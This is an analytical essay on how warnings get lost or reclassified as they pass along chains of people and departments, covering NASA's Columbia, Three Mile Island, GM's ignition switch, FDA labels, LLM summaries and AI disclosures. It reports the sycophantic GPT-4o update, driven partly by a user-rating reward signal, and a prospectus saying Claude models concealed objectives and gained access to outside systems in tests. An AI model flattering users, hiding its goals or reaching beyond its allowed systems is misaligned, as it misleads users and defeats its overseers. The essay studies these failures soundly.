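Organisational pressure looks like a better explanation than slide layout, though it also affected the slides. Two problems would have remained even with a better layout. On 23 January the Debris Assessment Team discussed adding a slide saying it still wanted images of the wing. Its members knew that managers had already said no, and they dropped the idea. A few days later an engineer simulated landings with two flat tyres. He sent the favourable results to a wide audience, but the worst ones only to his managers and selected colleagues.

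Still, eight days remained before re-entry, and a slide headed "Irrelevance of Two Models" would have been much harder to summarise as "no issue". We can't tell from a single accident whether Ham would then have asked for images. AI teams also rely on slides, usually with a colleague there to explain them. NASA's engineers had someone to explain the slides at 7 a.m., but that didn't help when McCormack spoke without them at 8 a.m.

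### When a language model writes the summary

A buyer with a 212-page system card may well ask a chatbot for the main points. This adds a hand-off to a language model that took no part in the tests. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) measured how well such summaries keep to the limits of scientific findings. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles, from ten models: four from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-4.5), three versions of Anthropic's Claude, two of Meta's LLaMA, and DeepSeek.

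The researchers counted a conclusion as generalised if it made a claim about a whole category without saying how many ("parental warmth is protective"), described the results in the present tense, or recommended an action. They compared each summary with the text it came from. One original concluded that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3 turned this into a statement that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added the word "safe".

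Overall, the odds of a generalised conclusion were twice as high in the models' summaries as in the original abstracts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they can exaggerate a difference. An increase from 20% to 65%, for instance, roughly triples the share but multiplies the odds by more than seven. The table therefore gives percentages. It covers six models and 100 medical abstracts, 20% of which already contained a generalised conclusion. The researchers tested each model both with a plain request and with an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

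| Model | Generalised conclusions, plain request | Generalised conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely in five of the six models and roughly doubled their odds across the whole study. Peters and Chin-Yee cautiously suggest that this may resemble the way people told not to think of a pink elephant immediately think of one. The models may also not treat a broader claim as an inaccuracy. Asking them instead to keep every number, condition and untested case might work better.

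Claude was the exception throughout, as none of its three versions differed significantly from the original abstracts. Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random a model's wording is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76%, but many chatbot websites don't let users change this setting.

The researchers also compared the models with people on 100 full medical articles, using expert summaries of the same articles from NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained generalised conclusions. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, taken together, the odds of containing one were nearly five times as high as for the experts' summaries. The comparison is demanding because the experts were specialists writing for other specialists. A university press office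 or a company's marketing department might well do worse.

These results don't carry over directly to AI documentation. The measure depends on the form of a sentence, so "the model invents text after long pauses" would count as generalised even though it's a good warning. A test on system cards would have to list the caveats in each card and count how many the summaries keep. The percentages also may not hold for current models, because developers have released many new ones since the last tests in March 2025. Those may well do better, but most of the newer models in this study overgeneralised more than the older ones.

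### When the message grows more alarming

Summaries by NASA's managers and most of the language models erred towards confidence, but people can also distort a message in the other direction. In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) passed information about the risks of triclosan, a widely used antibacterial agent with disputed side effects, along 15 chains of people, analysing up to ten in each. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan and then talked to a second person, who talked to a third, and so on. The researchers recorded every conversation and tracked 61 pieces of information.

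Most of the content disappeared quickly. In one typical chain, the first speaker mentioned 30 pieces of information, of which 13 reached the next position and 3 reached the end, all 3 distorted. Across the chains, losses were heaviest at the first two positions, and after that each piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every step. Side effects were no more likely to survive than personal anecdotes. The chains also ended on different topics, such as breastfeeding in one and Greenpeace protests in another.

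Statements that triclosan was dangerous lasted longer than statements that it was safe. On the researchers' fitted curves, about 24% of the negative statements remained at the tenth position in the chain, against 11% of the positive ones. The message therefore became more worrying as it got shorter. That doesn't make it a better warning, because someone at the end of such a chain may be anxious about triclosan without knowing at what dose it might be harmful, for whom or on what evidence, and can do little except avoid it altogether.

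Not everyone raised the alarm. Some speakers passed on more of the reassuring statements, and they tended to be the people who considered triclosan less dangerous. Listeners, in turn, moved towards the tone of what they heard. In the model that Moussaïd and colleagues built from these results, with risk on a scale from 0 to 1:

new judgement = old judgement + 0.45 × (negative share of the message − old judgement)

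A person who starts at 0.3 and hears a message that is 80% negative therefore moves to 0.3 + 0.45 × 0.5, or about 0.53. That person then tilts the message for the next listener. In simulations of like-minded groups, the message drifted towards the group's original opinion, even if it started neutral or on the other side.

The participants began fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, which probably explains much of the alarm. Product and sales staff who believe in their model are more likely to start out reassured, and the same mechanism would then make a warning milder at each step. They also have a launch date to meet, whereas the strangers discussing triclosan had no such deadline.

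Other experiments have found that reassurance spreads more easily than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players in a network could send each other "safe" or "danger" signals about a possible disaster. Safe signals travelled faster, even when they were false and the warnings were accurate. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* reports that this can change with experience. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further in later rounds. Buyers who have had a bad experience with one AI product may likewise be quicker to pass on a warning about the next, though a signalling game is very different from a purchasing department.

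### The arithmetic of repeated hand-offs

Small losses add up over several hand-offs. If each hand-off keeps a caveat with probability *r*, independently of the others, the chance that the caveat survives *n* hand-offs is *rⁿ*. If *r* is 0.9, the chance that it survives five hand-offs is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

| Chance of keeping a caveat at each hand-off | After 1 | After 3 | After 5 | After 10 |
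| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The top row matches the rate of loss after the first two positions in the triclosan chains. The people in those chains were talking from memory. Staff with a document in front of them should do better, but they would have to keep a caveat about 98% of the time at each hand-off for it to have a 90% chance of surviving five. Most warnings also contain more than one caveat. If each caveat has a 90% chance of surviving each hand-off, the chance that four separate caveats all survive five hand-offs is only 12%.

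Real hand-offs aren't independent, most importantly because the same pressure often acts on all of them. Suppose that half of a company's caveats are harmless and survive every hand-off. The other half are unwelcome because they could delay a launch, and each has a 0.8 probability of surviving each hand-off. The average is still 0.9 per hand-off. After five hand-offs, 66% of all the caveats survive, which is better than the 59% in the simple calculation. But the survivors include all of the harmless caveats and only 33% of the unwelcome ones. An auditor who only counted caveats would overestimate how well the company had preserved those that could have changed a decision.

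One person's edits also affect what the next person leaves out. A caveat moved to the last line of a slide is easier to omit from the next summary. The effect can also run the other way. In the triclosan chains, most of the loss came early, and what remained was more likely to be passed on.

A second route to the same reader helps if it is independent of the first. If each route keeps a caveat with probability 0.59, at least one of the two will deliver it with probability 0.83. At NASA, the log entry and the minutes both came from the same meeting, so neither could restore what McCormack had left out. AI summaries create a similar dependence between readers. If a thousand buyers each ask a different colleague about a system card, some will hear about a given caveat, but if they all read the same chatbot's summary, they may all miss it.

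The formula also treats a caveat as either kept or lost. McCormack told the Mission Management Team that there was a lot of uncertainty, so the formula would count that caveat as kept, but Ham's next question was whether the damage would mean replacing a tile.

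## How another department can misjudge a warning

By the time Linda Ham asked about replacing a tile, NASA's managers were treating the damage to Columbia as a repair job, a less urgent kind of problem. People can reclassify a warning this way even when they pass on every caveat and number accurately. A problem's category determines who looks at it, how soon, whether cost counts as an argument, and what happens if nobody deals with it. A department that receives a warning usually picks the category that fits its own work, and it may lack the one fact that would change its mind.

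### The memos before Three Mile Island

Babcock and Wilcox supplied the reactor systems for two American nuclear plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio and Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 24 September 1977, Davis-Besse lost its feedwater, which carries heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. Pressure in the circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it but stuck open. Emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into the circuit, a process called high pressure injection. The operators cut the injection back because a gauge showed the water level rising.

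The gauge measured the level in the pressurizer, a tank with a cushion of steam at the top that was attached to the circuit. Joseph Kelly, an engineer Babcock and Wilcox sent to investigate, worked out why it had misled them. Pressure had fallen so far that water in the circuit was boiling. The steam pushed water up into the tank, so the level rose while the plant was losing water. The core survived because the operators found the stuck valve within about 20 minutes and the reactor had been running at less than a tenth of full power.

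Kelly testified to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (*Transcript of Proceedings*, 1979) that he presented the sequence of events to about 30 colleagues. Afterwards Bert Dunn, who managed the company's analysis of emergency cooling, told him that cutting injection early could damage the core under other circumstances. After a second incident at Davis-Besse in October, Kelly asked the company's training instructors what they taught. They said they taught operators to check level, pressure and temperature before stopping injection, and none of them could explain why the Davis-Besse operators hadn't. Kelly was reassured about the training, but he wanted to make sure the written instructions matched it.

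On 1 November, Kelly sent seven people a memo with the subject "Customer Guidance on High Pressure Injection Operation". He proposed that operators keep injection running until the average temperature was stable or falling, the pressurizer level was rising, and the pressure was at least 1,600 pounds per square inch and rising. The pressure condition mattered most because in a leak like the one at Davis-Besse, the level rises while the pressure falls, so an operator who followed Kelly's rule would leave the pumps on.

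The memo's wording was much milder than the danger warranted. "I wonder what guidance, if any, we should be giving", Kelly wrote, and he meant it literally, since he didn't know what the company had already told its customers. He ended by asking the seven readers for their thoughts. None sent any, and he didn't follow up with them.

Babcock and Wilcox had a formal channel for such cases, called Preliminary Safety Concerns, which kept a problem before management until someone resolved it. Kelly didn't use it because he wasn't sure he had found a safety problem and thought Dunn was better qualified to judge. He put his own warning in a low category, regarding it as a "working memorandum," and sent no copy to Licensing, the department that ran the channel.

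The only reply came from Frank Walters, who wasn't on the list. He worked in Nuclear Service, the department that wrote operating instructions for customers. In a handwritten letter of 10 November, he told Kelly that he had also talked to training staff, and that the Davis-Besse operators had responded correctly "considering how they had been trained". He added that he assumed pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak, and that the training was based on the same assumption.

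Walters's letter should have worried Kelly a great deal. At Davis-Besse, the reactor's pressure and the water level in its pressurizer had moved in opposite directions, so if Walters was right about the training, operators at other plants would make the same mistake. But Kelly had already heard from the instructors, and he decided that Walters was confused or had asked them the wrong questions. He didn't go back to Walters or the instructors to clear up the contradiction. When a commissioner told him that his account of talking with the instructors sounded "too pat", Kelly answered that he had worked with two of them and trusted them. He saw the letter as useful only as a reason to take the problem to Dunn.

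Dunn wrote two memos to James Taylor, the head of Licensing, in February 1978. In the first, he warned that the same event in a reactor at full power could have uncovered the core and damaged the fuel, and he urged prompt correction. In the second, he reported that he and Nuclear Service staff had met and agreed on the words to send to customers. Kelly read this and considered the problem solved, but nobody had sent the agreed text.

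### The objection from Nuclear Service

In August 1978, D. F. Hallman, a manager in Nuclear Service, sent a memo to Bruce Karrasch, who ran Kelly's unit, Plant Integration. Hallman explained that Nuclear Service had not told the plants to change anything because it was worried about a different hazard. If operators left the pumps on, they might fill the whole circuit with water, including the pressurizer. Engineers call this "going solid". Water hardly compresses, so without the pressurizer's cushion of steam, a little extra water can raise the pressure sharply. Hallman asked whether a pressure spike could damage the system before the relief valves opened, and what a surge of water would do to the pipes and tank beyond them. He acknowledged Dunn's warning about the core and asked Karrasch's unit to settle the matter.

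Walters had raised the same worry in November, and it was reasonable. Nuclear Service was about to tell customers to do something that operators tried hard to avoid, and it would have to answer for any equipment they broke. The dispute was partly what Carlile would call pragmatic, since the analysts were responsible for the core and Nuclear Service for its customers' plants. But it also depended on a technical question that someone could have answered.

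At the hearing in July 1979, a commissioner asked Kelly what harm would come from leaving the injection on. Kelly replied that water would eventually discharge through the relief valves while the pumps kept cooling the core, and he agreed that this was "nothing of real consequence". His answer suggests that Hallman's questions in 1978 needed an analysis and a decision within weeks. It doesn't prove that the questions were trivial, because Kelly gave it after the accident and wasn't the company's expert on emergency cooling.

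Karrasch and Hallman were both among the seven people who received Kelly's memo in November 1977. Nine months later, Hallman was asking Karrasch to resolve the question it had raised. Sending it to Plant Integration made sense, because that department coordinated the work of separate engineering groups. But neither department had a deadline, and the plants kept their old instructions in the meantime.

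Dunn had described the hazard in the old practice, but waiting still looked cautious to Nuclear Service because it avoided a new hazard. The department asked for evidence that the change was safe without asking the same of the old practice. It could also have sent out the part of the warning that nobody there had reason to dispute, that a stuck valve at Davis-Besse had made pressure and level move in opposite directions. A two-sentence notice would have told operators not to rely on the level alone, without requiring anyone to fill a reactor with water.

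On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island lost its feedwater. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose as the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection. They took more than two hours to discover the open valve, and part of the core melted. Babcock and Wilcox still had not sent the plants a new instruction, almost 17 months after Kelly's memo.

Kelly pointed out that the Davis-Besse operators found the valve much sooner and kept two of their four coolant pumps running, while those at Three Mile Island shut down all four. Still, when the Commission's chairman asked whether following the steps in the memo would have changed the accident substantially for the better, Kelly said yes. A few minutes earlier, another commissioner had asked whether passing on the news from Davis-Besse would have prevented the accident. Kelly couldn't say, because he had thought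 the operators already knew what to do.

### A missing link at General Motors

Engineers at General Motors (GM) discussed a faulty ignition switch for years without knowing that it could disable the airbags. The switch, used in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars, turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a bump from the driver's knee could turn it from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags wouldn't inflate in a crash.

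GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, and the recall grew to 2.59 million. Bloomberg's *GM to Pay $900 Million After Probe* (2015) linked at least 124 deaths to the switch. GM had acknowledged 15, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long, and his law firm interviewed more than 230 witnesses. In *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told the Senate that GM's engineers knew all about the stalls but did not consider them a safety issue. They reasoned that a driver could still steer to the side of the road. The engineers who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not know that turning the key to "accessory" disabled the airbags. Switching airbags off makes sense in a parked car, but Jalopnik's *GM's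 Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* recounts that staff failed to realise the airbags would also switch off when a moving car shut down.

So the stalls went into the "customer convenience" category, for problems that are annoying but not especially serious. GM's staff seem to have believed the label. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes how Joseph Taylor, the quality manager for the Cobalt programme, had a car stall while he was driving it. He still considered it a matter of convenience.

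The category determined how GM argued about repairs. Employees told Valukas's team that they received two conflicting messages from the company: "when safety is at issue, cost is irrelevant" and "cost is everything". The two are compatible if somebody first decides which problems are about safety, but that decision then determines which message applies. Once GM had classified the stalls as a convenience issue, several committees could debate whether each possible repair was worth the money. Valukas attributed this focus on cost to the failure to recognise a safety defect.

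A GM chronology published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) shows how little attention the label attracted. In October 2004, staff reported that the key could turn while someone was driving. GM closed the report without action, under a code meaning that the part met requirements, although Valukas found that the switch was far below the company's own specification. In June 2005, GM opened an investigation into stalling Cobalts and closed it five days later with a plan to send dealers a bulletin.

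### How "stall" disappeared from the bulletin

GM described the fault to its dealers twice in 2005. In February it sent them a "Preliminary Information", a notice about a possible problem that has no solution yet. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) records that GM used the word "stall" and told dealers to advise customers to remove unessential items from their key chains. Late in the year, GM issued a service bulletin. The draft also included "stall", but product investigators removed the word, according to CNN's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), which drew on Valukas's findings. The final version warned only of the "potential for the driver to inadvertently turn off the ignition".

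| Date | Document and readers | How GM described the problem | Advice or action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2005 | Notice to dealers | Drivers may turn off the ignition by accident, and the car may stall | Tell customers to lighten their key chains |
| Late 2005 | Service bulletin to dealers and the federal regulator | Drivers may turn off the ignition by accident | Lighten the key chain and fit an insert in the key |
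| 2009 | Presentation to a chief executive | A warranty cost | Reduce the cost |
| Later, undated | Internal recall document | The airbags will not deploy unless the ignition is in "run" | Safety recall |

The bulletin kept the practical advice from the February notice and even improved it, since dealers could now fit an insert to limit how far the key ring swung. But it left out the reason to take the advice seriously. A driver who hears that the ignition might switch off may think of an inconvenience in a car park, while "stall" at least suggests an engine dying in traffic.

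The February notice also had weaknesses. It went to dealers and not to owners, so it could help only people whose dealer passed it on. It didn't mention the airbags, because its writers didn't know the problem affected them. But its title included the words "Loss of Electrical Systems", and someone who knew how the airbags got their power might have made the connection more easily from those words than from "inadvertently turn off the ignition".

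By 2009, GM's description of the ignition problem left out even more of what happened on the road. According to CNN, the presentation covered only the cost of warranty repairs for the ignition and didn't mention accidents, deaths or airbags that failed to inflate. A later GM document, also published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014), finally connected the ignition to the airbags in one line, along with 23 allegations that front airbags had failed to deploy. GM was considering key inserts for $14.2 million or new switches for $37.7 million. It had also debated the cost of repairs in 2005, but this time the proposal was for a safety recall.

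### Did GM misunderstand or look away?

The quality manager who drafted the bulletin told Valukas's team that "stall" was a "hot" word, which GM generally avoided in bulletins because it might raise a safety concern and suggest that the company should recall the cars. Others at GM confirmed that such language might attract the regulator's attention. This makes it hard to believe that staff honestly thought stalling had nothing to do with safety. At the very least, they knew that people outside the company would disagree.

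The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, went further and called Valukas's report a corporate defence against criminal charges. It pointed to a 1976 court ruling against GM, in which the judge found that a car that stops running endangers its driver. In May 2004, months before the first report in the chronology, GM's senior committees had approved a safety recall of two other models because they could stall. Earlier that month the regulator had shown GM a survey of 76 owners of the affected vehicles, all of whom considered stalling a safety hazard.

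The Center for Auto Safety makes a strong case that GM as a company knew stalling could be a safety defect. Its evidence that the Cobalt engineers knew about the airbags is weaker, and Valukas's account is plausible there. Both explanations probably apply. The engineers' ignorance made the fault seem minor to them, and avoiding certain words made it less likely that a dealer or regulator would correct them. GM later admitted to concealment, but *General Motors Agrees to Deferred Prosecution Agreement and a $900 Million Forfeiture* dates the non-disclosure from the spring of 2012 to about February 2014, so the admission doesn't show what anyone believed in 2005.

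People outside GM were the first to find the link between the switch and the airbag failures. Gardner Business Media's *GM Recall Report Details Chronic Engineering Failures* lists an accident investigator with the Wisconsin state police, researchers at Indiana University and lawyers for crash victims, all of whom told the company. The 2007 police report was in GM's files, but the lawyers and engineers working on the airbag cases learned of it only in 2014. GM also had a review committee of engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle and were supposed to notice when a fault in one part affected another. The committee reviewed the switch in March 2005, along with two proposed solutions, neither of which improved the switch itself.

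In 2006 the engineer who had approved the original switch authorised a stronger one but kept the same part number, which caused more confusion. For years, investigators couldn't understand why cars from 2008 onwards had such different accident records from earlier ones when they apparently had the same switch. An expert working for a crash victim's lawyer found the explanation in 2013 by taking the switches apart and comparing them.

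### The GPT-4o update

AI companies also change products without changing the name. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, under the same name. OpenAI expected users to notice little and did not actively announce the update. But the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

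A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the update came to be released. OpenAI reviewed new versions with automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests checked for serious harms, mostly from malicious users, and could block a launch. Experienced staff also talked to each model, in what the company informally called "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one.

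The automated results generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not call it sycophantic, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy.

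OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of what it calls the testers' "subjective flags", and it chose to launch. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

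The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. The update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and it notes that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. But the A/B test measured those ratings too, among other things, and good ratings could show that the model had learned to please the people who give them without showing whether that was a good idea. The testers' unease was vague, but they were judging the model by a different standard, OpenAI's written principles for how it should behave.

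Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evals and A/B tests overrule the testers (Willison, 2025). OpenAI reached much the same conclusion a week after the rollout. It promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to test for sycophancy before each launch, let volunteers try some models early, and list known limitations even for small updates.

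OpenAI was reclassifying again, this time upwards, by making behaviour problems a reason to block a launch. Before April 2025, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not by itself have stopped a launch. The same result now has much more force, though how much depends on who can invoke the block. The company has promised to consider testers' impressions, but it can still give them little weight.

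### What would have helped

Dunn's memos at Babcock and Wilcox were much stronger than Kelly's, yet they also stalled. Nuclear Service understood Dunn's warning but was concerned about a competing hazard, and no one was responsible for comparing the two. An even stronger warning might have helped, but it would not have answered Hallman's questions. A better process would have assigned someone to compare the hazards by a fixed date and set an interim rule for the plants until the decision.

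At GM, urgency alone would have done little good either, because the people in charge didn't know that switching off the ignition also disabled the airbags. Readers are more likely to connect a warning with what they know if it describes what the system does, as well as the consequence the writer has in mind. An airbag engineer who reads "The engine may stall" may think only about the engine, but is more likely to think about airbags if the warning says "The ignition can leave the run position at speed, and everything that depends on it will shut down."

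The same applies to AI models. Suppose a test team finds that a model often ignores the last tenth of a long document. The warning "Summaries may miss some details" would be true but too vague to be useful. If the team instead says that the omissions occur at the end, a hospital whose records list allergies on the last page can see the danger at once, even if the team has never heard of it.

Recording the reason whenever someone puts a warning in a low category would also help. If the record said "Convenience issue, because the driver can still steer, brake and rely on the airbags," an engineer could check that claim in an afternoon. But a written reason only protects people if someone checks it. GM's stated reason for closing the first report in 2004 was that the part met requirements, and nobody measured the switch for years.

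OpenAI's testers could report only an impression, not a fact or a competing hazard, and the company had not decided in advance how an impression could affect a launch. Giving each tester a veto would be excessive, but a company could agree to delay a launch for a few days when several experienced testers are uneasy, and use the time to find out why. In April 2025, this rule would have given OpenAI a chance to write the sycophancy test it lacked. It would also have made the decision less awkward, because nobody would have had to argue on launch day that an impression should outweigh measured results.

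### The problem of hindsight

These warnings all look obvious to someone who knows what happened next. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable than it was. Kelly had investigated Davis-Besse himself and written the memo. He testified that on the day of the accident at Three Mile Island, he was at a colleague's house near the plant while fragments of news came in by telephone. Yet it didn't occur to him that the same thing was happening again. When he later saw the graphs, he said, "it was obvious to me what had happened". If Kelly couldn't recognise the accident as it happened, it is unfair to expect Karrasch or Hallman to have foreseen it from a memo.

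In 1977, Kelly also didn't know how often relief valves like the one at Davis-Besse had failed. He told the Commission that he had only recently read a report of perhaps 20 such failures. If he had cited that number in his memo, he could have argued that the danger was recurring. His colleagues may instead have seen a single complicated incident that the plant's staff had resolved on their own.

Choosing cases by their outcome adds to the distortion. Investigators reconstruct the correspondence that came before an accident, but hardly anyone does this for a warning that turned out to be wrong. Babcock and Wilcox, GM and OpenAI must all have received many warnings they rightly set aside, and some of those were probably worded more strongly than Kelly's.

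Writing about GPT-4o, the newsletter Interconnects notes that odd models are common during development and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. With that many signals, a few will usually look bad by chance.

Some invented numbers show how much weight vague unease deserves. Suppose that 1 in 20 updates has a serious hidden fault. Testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates, but also about 20% of the sound ones. The chance that an update is faulty, given that testers are uneasy, is then:

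(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.20) = 0.04 ÷ 0.23, or about 17%

The testers would be raising a false alarm about five times out of six, but it could still make sense to listen to them. If a short delay is enough to find the fault, delaying is worthwhile whenever a bad launch would do more than about six times as much harm as the delay. That is very likely the case for a product with 500 million weekly users. Given these numbers, launching without further checks was a mistake even though the update was probably fine.

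It is fairer to judge the people involved by whether they took the easy steps available at the time than by whether they should have predicted the harm. Even without believing that a disaster was coming, Kelly could have asked Walters what he meant about the training, and GM's review committee could have asked which systems lose power when the key turns.

The evidence about what people knew also varies in quality. Kelly answered questions under oath with his memo in front of him. Valukas had access to GM's documents and staff, but GM was paying for the investigation. OpenAI wrote its own account within days and left out how many testers were uneasy and what exactly they reported. It also didn't say how many earlier updates had worried the testers and turned out well. An outsider would need that figure to replace the invented 20%.

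## Different documents for investors, regulators and users

OpenAI's staff could presumably look up how often uneasy testers had been wrong, but readers of the company's public account could not. Haste may explain that gap. Other gaps are deliberate. Companies write separate documents for investors, for regulators or outside reviewers, and for users, and choose different facts for each. All of these documents can be accurate and still leave every audience without enough facts to see the danger.

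### What the drug regulator knew and doctors didn't

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to approve a new drug before a company can sell it in the United States. As the medical blog GeriPal explains, the agency's reviewers weigh extensive data on benefits and side effects, raise questions, and state how certain they are that the drug does more good than harm. Doctors usually rely on the label, the official prescribing information, which is much shorter. In *Lost in Transmission* (2009), an article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Dartmouth researchers Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin compared the reviews with the labels. They found that critical information the FDA had when it approved a drug could be missing from both the label and the journal articles about it.

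One of their examples was Zometa, a drug for cancer patients. According to The People's Pharmacy's *Lost in Transmission*, a summary of the article, trials compared doses of 4 and 8 milligrams, and the higher dose worked no better but was more likely to cause kidney damage and death. The German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief reports that kidney damage affected 5.2% of patients on the higher dose and 2.3% on the lower one, while 33% died on the higher dose and 19% on the lower. The official information mentioned the kidney damage without numbers. It omitted the difference in deaths, even in a new edition in 2008.

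If the dose caused these differences, doubling it would damage the kidneys of about one extra patient in 34 and kill about one extra patient in 7. The label mentioned the kidney damage but left out the much larger risk of death. A doctor whose patient isn't improving may well consider doubling the dose, and if the only warning is about kidneys, it would seem reasonable to go ahead and order blood tests. Many of these patients were already seriously ill, so part of the gap in deaths could be due to chance. The FDA's reviewers had the data to judge that, but a doctor with only the label did not.

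Hohneker, Ericson and colleagues disputed this account in the same journal, in *FDA Drug Information That Never Reaches Clinicians* (2010). They called several of Schwartz and Woloshin's statements misleading and objected to the claim that the first Zometa label had omitted critical safety data. That objection doesn't explain why the deaths were still missing in 2008.

The label for Rozerem, a sleeping pill from the Japanese company Takeda, omitted how long volunteers took to fall asleep in laboratory tests and how they said they slept. International Business Times' *Key information missing from U.S. drug labels* reports that younger adults took 24 minutes to fall asleep on the drug and adults over 64 took 31, compared with 38 minutes on a placebo. The volunteers themselves reported no improvement in how quickly they fell asleep, how long they slept or how well.

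A doctor who knows that the FDA approved Rozerem for insomnia will reasonably conclude that it works, and in the laboratory it did. But most patients take a sleeping pill to feel that they slept better, so they might not pay for one that helps them fall asleep seven minutes sooner, a difference they won't notice.

These facts could go missing without anyone lying. In an interview quoted by the Geisel School of Medicine, Schwartz said that the drug company writes the prescribing information, negotiates it with the FDA, and then gets the agency's approval. The FDA's own reviews are too long to be useful to a busy doctor, as GeriPal points out, and the reviewers' doubts almost never reach the label. Sepracor, which made another sleeping pill, told reporters that doctors could always ask the company for more detail than the FDA wanted on the label. That's true, but a doctor who doesn't know that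 more patients died on the higher dose of a drug won't think to ask about it.

The FDA knew that its drug labels had problems. In 2006 it added a highlights section to draw attention to warnings and approved uses, and issued guidance on reporting trial results. Even so, according to *FDA drug information that never reaches the clinician*, the labels of at least two of the drugs Schwartz and Woloshin studied did not improve. In 2009 the US government set aside $1.1 billion for research comparing medical treatments, but nothing for spreading findings it already had. Schwartz and Woloshin concluded, "We need to disseminate what is already known" (Dartmouth Medical School, 2009).

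### Anthropic's prospectus and its help pages

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus, which describes its business and what could go wrong with it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. The cover carries a notice that neither the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) nor any other regulator has judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate. In this respect a prospectus gets less checking than a drug label, but the company has another reason to be thorough, because shareholders can sue if it omits a risk.

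Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. At 250 words a minute, it takes more than four and a half hours to read. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also told investors that its models had become better at concealing their objectives, and that this might make it less able to measure how well aligned they are.

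On 17 November, Anthropic filed a third amended version of its prospectus. Brittney Ball, who writes a newsletter about technical documentation, picked six disclosures from its section on risks and looked for the same facts on the pages Claude's users read. She published the results a day later in *This Week In AI Docs* (2026). A disclosure scored 2 if a page for users carried the same specific fact, 1 if users got a weaker version or the fact was public only on a research page, and 0 if Ball found it only in the prospectus.

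Anthropic scored 6 points out of 12. Of the six disclosures, one reached users in full, four reached them in a weaker form or were on pages they would have to seek out, and one appeared only in the prospectus. The table describes three of the six, following Ball's account.

| Subject | What Anthropic told investors | What a user can find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented answers | Claude can state things that are false | A help article, dated 16 March, that names the problem, explains it and tells users to check high-stakes advice |
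| Children using Claude | Minors have got past the company's safeguards | A help article, dated 18 May, on how Anthropic detects users under 18, disables their accounts and verifies ages |
| Break-ins during tests | Claude models gained access to real outside systems | A research post from September, in the alignment section of Anthropic's website |

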